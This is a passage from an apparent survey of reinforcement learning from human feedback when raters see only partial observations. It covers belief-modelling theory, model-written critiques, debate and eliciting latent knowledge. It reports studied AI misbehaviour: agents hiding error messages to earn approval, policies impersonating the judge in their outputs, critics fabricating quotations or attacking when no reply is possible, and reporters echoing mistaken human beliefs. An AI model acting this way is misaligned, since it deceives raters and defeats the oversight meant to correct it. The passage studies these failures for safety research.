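| The system installs Python, then fails to install NumPy | 0 |

The first two rows show that a failure costs 1 compared with doing nothing. Adding that 1 back to the last row gives the value of installing Python and then stopping, which is 1. At 90% trust in a silent success, a log that does not mention NumPy has an apparent return of 5.5. The learner can solve

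0.9 × (value of a silent success) + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5

and find that a silent success is worth 6.

This works only because returns are assumed to be sums of rewards for separate states. If raters minded a failed NumPy installation more once Python was in place, the learner could no longer use the second row to infer the penalty for the failure in the third row. Without any restriction on the return function, the ambiguity would be the whole kernel of B, and a silent success could have any value as long as the value of stopping offset it. The restriction does not help in the CUDA example, because the two kinds of success look alike in every episode where they occur.

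Random noise in what raters see is easier to correct than missing information. Suppose a poor camera swaps two equally likely outcomes 20% of the time, and the rater knows this. On seeing either outcome, the rater is 80% sure that it happened, so the apparent gap in return between the outcomes is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the true gap. Dividing by 0.6 recovers the true gap. Lang and colleagues prove that with noise of this general kind and a rater who reasons correctly, the rater's choices determine the return function even if the learner does not know what the rater saw each time.

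### Training with a known belief

Lang and colleagues tested the idea in their simulated tasks. They gave the learner the rater's exact belief in addition to the exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of trajectories. The table compares the result with that of standard training.

| Example | Standard training | Training that models the belief | Truly best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Hide errors | Hide errors | Ordinary logging |
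| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Ordinary logging | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Stop | Ordinary logging | Ordinary logging |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Verbose logging | Ordinary logging | Ordinary logging |

Modelling the belief produced the best plan in three of the four cases, while standard training never did. The theory predicts the two NumPy results, because nothing stays hidden in those cases. The failure in the first row is also consistent with the theory, which allows return functions that favour hiding errors.

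The good result in the second row is less reassuring, because the same kind of ambiguity remains and Lang and colleagues attribute the result to luck. A return function that gave 111 to a success with errors suppressed and −89 to an ordinary success could fit the same choices if the rater thought the two equally likely. Hiding errors would then have an expected return of 0.1 × 111 + 0.9 × (−5) = 6.6, compared with 1 for stopping. The learner reached the same policy in all ten training runs, so "luck" probably means that the learning procedure happened to arrive at a harmless return function among those that fit. A different procedure, or different starting values, might lead to a different one.

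Lang and colleagues construct a case in which modelling the belief can even make matters worse, because some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to a worse policy than the one standard training selects. They suggest looking for learning methods that find safe return functions among those that fit, or that act cautiously when those functions conflict. In the CUDA example, the data don't show which kind of success is better, so a cautious learner might choose the plan whose worst plausible value is highest. Its choice would depend on which values the developer considered plausible.

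### How accurate the model of the rater must be

No developer will know raters' beliefs exactly, and beliefs differ from one rater to another. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes are tolerable if the ambiguity is zero. Suppose that the learner uses a belief table that differs from the true one by at most ρ, and picks the return function whose apparent returns come closest to the observed ones. For small enough ρ,

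error in the inferred returns ≤ ρ × (size of the true returns) × Q

where Q depends on the true belief and on how returns add up, but not on ρ. Halving the mistake in the assumed belief therefore halves the bound. A limit on the error in returns also limits how much value the trained policy can lose.

However, Q can be very large. It grows when the rater's feedback barely depends on some part of the return function, as the NumPy example shows. There, solving the equation with the wrong level of trust gives

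inferred advantage = true advantage × (actual trust / assumed trust)

where the advantage is how much more a silent success is worth than stopping. The true figure is 5. In each row below, the developer's estimate of trust is wrong by five percentage points, and the installation succeeds half the time.

| Actual trust | Assumed trust | Inferred advantage | Plan that training selects |
|---|---|---|---|
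| 90% | 85% | 5.3 | Ordinary logging |
| 90% | 95% | 4.7 | Ordinary logging |
| 10% | 5% | 10 | Ordinary logging |
| 10% | 15% | 3.3 | Verbose logging |

The mistake hardly matters at 90% trust. At 10% trust, the rater scarcely considers a silent success when the log does not mention NumPy, so their opinion of that log carries little information about a silent success's value. To infer that value, the learner has to scale up a weak signal, which also scales up its own mistake. In the last row, it undervalues silent successes and produces a long log that the rater does not want, which is the overjustification that modelling the belief was supposed to prevent. The third row looks harmless only because the installation is likely to succeed. If it succeeded 10% of the time, an inferred advantage of 10 would make the attempt seem worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, when it is really worth −0.4 and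 the system should stop.

The learner can also misjudge how raters choose, even if it knows what they believe. Lang and colleagues cite work by Skalse and Abate showing that this mistake can lead to wrong inferences about the reward. A wrong value of β changes only the scale of the inferred reward if the true β is the same for every comparison, but it can mislead the learner if β varies. Suppose that accuracy is worth 2 and a pleasant tone is worth 1, but that raters judge accuracy unreliably (β = 0.5) and tone reliably (β = 2). They pick the more accurate answer 73% of the time when two answers differ only in accuracy, and the more pleasant one 88% of the time when they differ only in tone. A learner that assumes β = 1 for every comparison infers that accuracy is worth 1 and tone 2, so it will give up accuracy for tone.

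A model can also predict choices very well and still be far wrong about values. Suppose one label in 200 is reversed and the learner does not allow for it. Its predictions of raters' preferences are then off by at most half a percentage point. But reversed labels shrink large gaps in value most, so the learner infers a gap of 0.99 when the true gap is 1, and only 5.3 when the true gap is 10. A developer who checked the model's predictions would find them excellent in both cases. The error matters most when one option is far better than the other, such as a safe action against a disastrous one.

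### Beliefs about features

Lang and colleagues' method needs a probability for every trajectory that could lie behind every observation. Nobody could write such a table for a chatbot, and people do not think that way. Lang and Forré, who treat the return as a weighted sum of features, therefore describe a rater's belief by how strongly the rater thinks each feature is present:

true return = sum of (weight × actual strength)

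apparent return = sum of (weight × believed strength)

The learner has to find the weights from the apparent returns, then combine these weights with the actual strengths. For simplicity, Lang and Forré assume that the rater can state apparent returns as numbers.

In one of their examples, a learner wants to find out what kind of story a child called Alice likes. Children are known to care about four features, and Alice rates four stories:

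| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 contain only non-linear storytelling and moral lessons, so their two equations are enough to find the weights of those features, which are 2 for the storytelling and −1 for the lessons. Story 1 then gives −2 for rule-breaking, and story 3 gives 1 for scariness. From these four ratings, the learner can predict Alice's rating of any other story whose features it knows.

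Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. This is guaranteed if the learner can build every possible trajectory's actual features by adding and subtracting multiples of the features the rater believed were present in the observations. Prior knowledge can substitute for missing observations. If Alice had not rated story 3, the learner could not tell how she feels about scariness. But if it knew that a child's liking for scariness is always the exact opposite of their liking for moral lessons, it could infer her 1 for scariness from her −1 for moral lessons.

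### Learning from raters who miss things

The method can also use feedback from a rater who makes mistakes. Lang and Forré consider a rater who reviews code and overlooks a security vulnerability. Suppose that valid code is worth 2, a vulnerability is worth −10, and the learner has already learned the value of valid code from other programs. The rater reviews two valid programs, each with a vulnerability, but notices only one vulnerability, so the ratings are −8 and 2. A learner that assumes the rater saw everything has two different ratings for the same features. Its closest fit is their average, −3, which implies that a vulnerability is worth only −5. If the learner's model of the rater correctly specifies which vulnerability was missed, the learner recovers the true −10 from the other program.

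If the rater never notices any vulnerability, the feedback is consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one. Lang and Forré show that the learner could then reward vulnerabilities. Knowing that the rater misses them does not help the learner, because the ratings contain no information about how much the rater would mind them. The same is true of a quality that raters never think about, such as how an online shop stores passwords.

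Comparisons make the problem harder than ratings do, because they determine apparent returns only up to an added constant. This is harmless when raters see everything, but it may not be with feature beliefs. If we add 1 to all of Alice's ratings, they become −2, 2, 1 and 5. The differences between stories stay the same, so her comparisons do too. But the weight for moral lessons changes from −1 to 1, and the weight for scariness from 1 to 0. From comparisons alone, the learner could not tell whether Alice likes or dislikes moral lessons. Lang and Forré prove that the constant does no harm if the strengths of all features add up to the same total in every observation and every trajectory. Alice's stories do not meet this condition, because the strengths add up to 5 in story 4 and to 2 in each of the others.

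Lang and Forré's approach could also be circular. A belief model could have a single feature, "goodness", whose actual strength is the true return and whose believed strength is the apparent return. This model would fit perfectly but be useless, because specifying it would require already knowing the true return. The approach is worthwhile only if features and beliefs are easier to specify than values.

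### Models that are broad enough without being exact

Developers do not have a list of the features that raters care about, so Lang and Forré do not require the learner to know the true belief model. The learner needs only a model that covers the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of true and apparent returns that the true model can. A covering model may use quite different features. It may also leave more ambiguity than the true model, because it allows more possibilities. But Lang and Forré prove that if it leaves no ambiguity, it recovers the true return function exactly.

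They illustrate this with a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. Pressing the button is worth 1, and pressing anywhere else is worth nothing. The rater watches from below and can't tell how far up the grid anything is. The rater thinks only about whether the hand and the button are in the same square, side by side or diagonally opposite, while the learner's model lists all 16 combinations of their positions.

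If the model allows a separate reward for each combination, ambiguity remains. Take two positions that are top-to-bottom mirror images, with the hand next to the button in both. They look the same from below, so the learner could add 1 to the reward for pressing in one and subtract 1 in the other without changing any apparent return. If the model requires mirror images to have equal rewards, the learner can't do this, and the ambiguity disappears. The covering model works here because it is broad enough to include the rater's values but excludes the alternatives the learner could confuse with them. Choosing such a model requires knowing in advance that the rater doesn't care which way up the scene is. If the rater did care, the restricted model would no longer cover the rater's values, and the guarantee would not apply.

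### A proposal to build belief models from AI systems

For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose using foundation models, large AI systems trained on broad data, to supply the features. Such a model turns any input into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. Research on language models suggests that many human concepts correspond to simple weighted sums of these numbers. If the concepts that raters care about do too, nobody needs to list them. The procedure has three steps:

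1. Give a foundation model the same observations that the rater saw, in a form that makes it understand them as the rater did.
2. Find weights on its internal numbers that predict the rater's feedback.
3. Apply the same weights to the internal numbers of a capable model that reads the full trajectory, and use the result as the reward.

The approach is easiest to apply when the rater's only problem is missing information, so that a more capable reader of the same observation would learn nothing more from it. The same model can then serve in both roles. This is almost ordinary RLHF, except that developers fit the reward model using only what the rater saw, then give it the full trajectory when it scores the policy. In the CUDA example, it would learn from the logs and then score the complete record, including suppressed errors. By contrast, the reward model in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment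 did not receive the story at either stage, so it could not apply what it had learned to the facts.

When raters see everything but fail to understand it, the model in the first step has to share their misunderstandings. If it recognises a vulnerability that the rater missed, the procedure treats the rater's approval as approval of vulnerable code, which is the error it was meant to correct. Lang and Forré suggest instructing the model to think like a typical human rater, training it further to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version of the same model.

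They describe this as the most speculative part of the proposal, and the evidence they cite is mixed. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal activity that a statement is false even when the model's output presents it as true. Telling the model to think like a rater might therefore change its answers without changing the representation that the method uses. However, another group trained a model to predict people's behaviour in psychology experiments and found that its internal representations could also predict the brain activity of people doing the same task. An earlier version of a model has a different weakness. It knows less than the final version, but it may not miss the same things that people miss.

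The model in the third step has to understand everything the rater cares about. For example, if the rater cares whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the model must be able to tell whether it is. Lang and Forré assume a model this capable because they are concerned with supervising future systems that exceed human abilities. The method would then learn only values from the raters and rely on the model for the facts.

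The proposal is theoretical, and Lang and Forré report no experiment on it. Their guarantees assume that the covering model is exactly right, and they offer no counterpart to the theorem about small errors in the assumed belief. They suggest starting with simulated raters whose features and beliefs are known, in small environments where the ambiguity can be calculated. Researchers could then vary how much the rater sees and compare the method with standard training. They could separately test the doubtful first step with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features people can interpret. If a model meant to imitate a rater's thinking still represents vulnerabilities that raters overlook, the method will misinterpret their feedback.

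Even after a successful test, raters would still need to recognise each possible kind of fault in at least some of the outputs they judge, though they would not need to understand every output.

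## Giving raters more to see and more help in judging

Developers can also improve the feedback itself, so that fewer errors reach the reward model. The shopping experiment did this by delaying the rating until the customer knew the outcome. Developers can also show raters more of what happened, help them judge it, or replace them with a model or an automatic test.

### Fuller records and their cost

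The direct remedy for limited observation is to show raters the record of an agent's actions and the output of its software tools. In the CUDA example, that would include the suppressed error message. A rater who sees it values the hidden failure at −5 instead of −2, so the agent no longer gains by hiding errors. The reward model needs the same record. If it receives only the log, it has to score a hidden failure the same as a decision to stop, no matter how well informed the raters were.

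Long records take time to read and skill to understand, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between many cheap judgements and a few well-informed ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured a similar trade-off. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on language tasks with two possible answers, using correct labels at a notional price of $1 each and labels from a much smaller model at $0.10 each. They trained the model on the cheap labels first. The table shows the best result for each budget.

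| Budget | Accuracy | Cheap labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

The best mixture for $257 comes to about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 correct ones. Larger models needed fewer labels, which favours buying fewer, better labels. Ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted, were enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach 92% on a test of general knowledge.

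The cheap labels came from a model, however, and its mistakes may not resemble those of people. Raters who see only a log all tend to make the same mistake. Suppose raters compare a hidden CUDA failure with a visible one. At β = 1, those with only the log prefer the hidden failure 88% of the time, and those with the full record prefer it 27% of the time. If the developer pools the comparisons, most of them favor the hidden failure until 62% come from raters with the full record. If a comparison by one of these raters costs ten times as much as a cheap one, reaching 62% takes 94% of the budget. Saving the better-informed comparisons for the end of training, as Mallen and Belrose did, would probably require fewer of them.

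They also tried buying correct labels for the examples on which the partly trained model was least certain. This cost $257 and raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, which is within the margin of error. The method is poor at finding systematic errors, because a model trained on consistently wrong judgements will be confident about them. A random sample of episodes would at least include some of these errors.

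### Critiques written by models

Raters can overlook faults even when they can see the whole output. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave raters critiques written by a language model. Raters then found more flaws at every level of severity, in about the same time. The critiques helped most with noticing omissions, which readers seldom notice unaided, and helped modestly with finding inaccuracies. Raters also gave lower ratings, though these were not necessarily more accurate. Because the model had learned to write critiques from the same pool of raters, it may have missed the same kinds of flaws they did.

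OpenAI later trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report that its critiques won 63% of comparisons with human ones on code containing natural errors, and that it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". But it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms.

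False alarms matter because a rater who believes one will penalise good work. In the earlier example of a hard task, raters approved 90% of correct answers and 80% of answers with subtle errors, and after training at η = 5, 27% of answers were correct. If critiques cut approval of subtle errors to 50% and approval of correct answers to 85%, training raises that share to 49%. But if false alarms cut approval of correct answers to 60%, with approval of subtle errors still at 50%, the share is 21%, which is lower than with no critic.

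In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critique helps. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

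The critic raised that score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, though one of these gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. It made no clear difference in the other two pairings. Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judges mostly stopped checking. Reviewers found that these judges had done their own checking in 61–82% of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–53% with one. Before relying on a critic, a developer could measure whether it is better than the judge at telling right from wrong and whether the judge checks its claims, although five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

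All of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing. In a LessWrong discussion of the work, *When does debate help a weak judge*, a reader objected that the set-up was a grader with extra scaffolding, not an adversarial debate. The person who replied agreed that it was not adversarial.

### Debate before a less informed judge

In an adversarial debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 to train systems on questions the judge could not answer alone. They hoped lies would be harder to defend than to expose, and that the debaters would narrow their disagreement to a claim the judge could check.

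Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single system argues for one answer. Ordinary RLHF is similar, because the rater hears only from the system being judged. A persuasive adviser can mislead such a judge. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and were less accurate as a result.

Debate's early successes came from tasks in which the judge could not see the evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that the judge could not read. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael cautioned that the model judge in an earlier experiment had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, which made this alternative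 to debate, called consultancy, look especially bad. Arnesen, Rein and Michael therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). Debate was still the only method in which models that argued better led to significantly better judgements.

In these experiments, debate partly makes up for limited observation, since each side has a reason to quote what the other left out. According to Elasky and colleagues, the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

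In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges who lacked knowledge rather than access to a text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the arguments. The researchers recruited human judges so that about half started with a mistaken view of the general topic. They did not give such views to the model judges in the table.

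| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate raised people's accuracy to 57.6%, but from a starting point below the 50% that guessing would give. With about 100 people in each condition, 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing, and a reward based on such judgements would still be wrong about two times in five. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy, and letting people discuss their verdicts added nothing. The most confident 28% of judgements were correct 75% of the time. A developer could train on those alone, but would then have little feedback on the questions that people find hardest.

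Debaters can also win by exploiting judges' cognitive biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge a debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used logical fallacies, jargon, extra length or anchoring (exploiting people's tendency to rely on what they hear first). The researchers gave these techniques to the right side as often as to the wrong one. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them.

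The true effect could be between about 3 and 14 points, and no single technique had a significant effect. The effect may also be smaller for unselected arguments, because Liu and colleagues kept only techniques that had swayed at least one of six model judges. Training can still amplify an advantage of this size, as it does with raters' preference for agreement. If a technique wins 58.6% of otherwise even contests, a debater that used it in 10% of its arguments would use it in 39% after training at η = 5. If both debaters learn the technique, their advantages may cancel out, but the judge then has to evaluate two manipulative arguments.

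Some judges may do better when advisers cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreement step by step. With one pair of advisers, the weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, but the two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. One risk is that advisers who share a misconception will agree on it without an opponent to challenge them.

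### What happens when debaters train against the judge

Most of these experiments used models that were already trained, whereas training gives a system many chances to discover what the judge will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker, unchanging model as the judge. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) is RLHF with a model instead of a human as the rater. They knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

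Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy exploited the judge even faster when the judge was shown two solutions to compare, as raters are in RLHF.

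Kenton and colleagues then added a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the proposer lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap. The stability may matter more than the two-point gain, because a developer without the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so when to stop training.

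The critic also exploited the judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also restricted honest explanations of subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. The researchers think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

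The LessWrong post *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a similar experiment without a comparable restriction. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In one version, it first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The weak judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, but the proposer's accuracy kept rising.

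This is possible because training depends on differences in score. Suppose the attacks cut the acceptance rate from 90% to 45% for correct solutions and from 40% to 20% for wrong ones. Correct solutions still score higher, although the gap has halved. The finding comes from a single training run for each method, and its authors warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) imitated training by selecting the most successful of many attempts. Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic achieved little more. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that one independent critique provides most of the benefit.

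### Asking the model what it knows

A system that suppresses an error message may have information about the error that raters lack, so a developer could try to get the system to report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu (2021), describes the difficulty of doing this when people cannot check the answer.

LessWrong's summary of the problem describes a model that predicts what cameras will show. A planning program searches for actions that lead to good-looking predictions, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model must account for the tampering to predict the picture correctly, but the picture does not reveal it.

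A developer could train a "reporter", a network that reads the model's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the picture is genuine. The training answers have to come from people. Two very different reporters can learn to give them:

- A translator reports what the model's internal activity represents.
- A simulator works out what a person looking at the picture would believe, and reports that.

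Suppose people answer the question for 1,000 pictures and a tampered camera fools them in 10 cases. The translator's answers differ from theirs in those 10 cases, while the simulator's match all 1,000, so training favours the simulator. If the developer finds and removes the 10 mistakes, both reporters match the remaining 990 answers. Training then has no bias towards the translator from the data, and may produce whichever reporter is easier to learn.

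The two reporters differ only when people would be wrong, which is when a developer most needs the truth. In the robot hand example, the translator would report that the hand is hovering, while the simulator would report that it is grasping. A developer who relied on the simulator would reward the hovering, as the original raters did.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes a search for patterns in a model's internal activity that indicate the truth even when its output does not. Researchers still have to distinguish such patterns from ones that track what people would believe. EleutherAI writes on its project page that the usual approach to this problem is some version of asking the model what it thinks, and that no method is certain to recover what it knows.

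Some experiments in which the true answers were known are encouraging. Mallen and Belrose cite work by Burns and colleagues in which strong models, fine-tuned on unreliable labels from weaker ones, often gave more accurate answers than the labels. A model therefore does not always copy its teacher's mistakes, though mistakes that people make consistently may be easier to learn. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic could learn to classify solutions accurately when they used the true answers to reward it, but it made slow progress when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. These experiments show that models can have usable knowledge that a judge's verdicts fail to draw out, but they don't provide a way to obtain it when nobody has the true answers.

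### Replacing raters with models or tests

A model judge can read a long record quickly without getting tired, so it avoids some of the limits on a human rater's time. It may still repeat raters' errors, because developers often train judges on human preferences or choose them for their agreement with people. Elasky and colleagues cite a finding that strong models agree with human preferences more than 80% of the time. A judge that agreed every time would reproduce every human mistake. Partial agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. If people answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the judge agrees with them on 80%, the judge could be right on 60% to 100% of the questions.

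Model judges also tend to prefer longer answers, as people often do, and can be swayed by the order of the answers. Some favour their own output, a bias that human raters could not have. If a developer uses one model for every comparison, its biases affect all the data, whereas the biases of different human raters may partly cancel out. Using more copies of the model does not solve this. Carro and colleagues found that expanding a panel of model judges from three to seven did not significantly improve its final accuracy.

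Automatic tests avoid some of these problems, since a confident tone cannot help a program pass. But a test suite is also a partial observation, because it shows what a program does on only a few of its possible inputs. Suppose the task is to sort a list and keep any repeated entries, but none of the test lists contains a repeat. A program that deletes repeats then gets the same reward as a correct one. The reward counts untested behaviour as correct, just as a rater who never suspects hidden failures would.

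Tests can also be wrong in the other direction, by checking for something the instructions don't require. Training then penalises correct programs. Elasky and colleagues found mismatches between instructions and tests in BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, through arguments between models, and built a corrected version. A critic can therefore help check the tests as well as the programs.

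The automatic check in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment covered only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number through faulty reasoning earned full reward. This is harmless if people need only the number, but otherwise sound reasoning is another quality left out of the reward, like the online shop's security.
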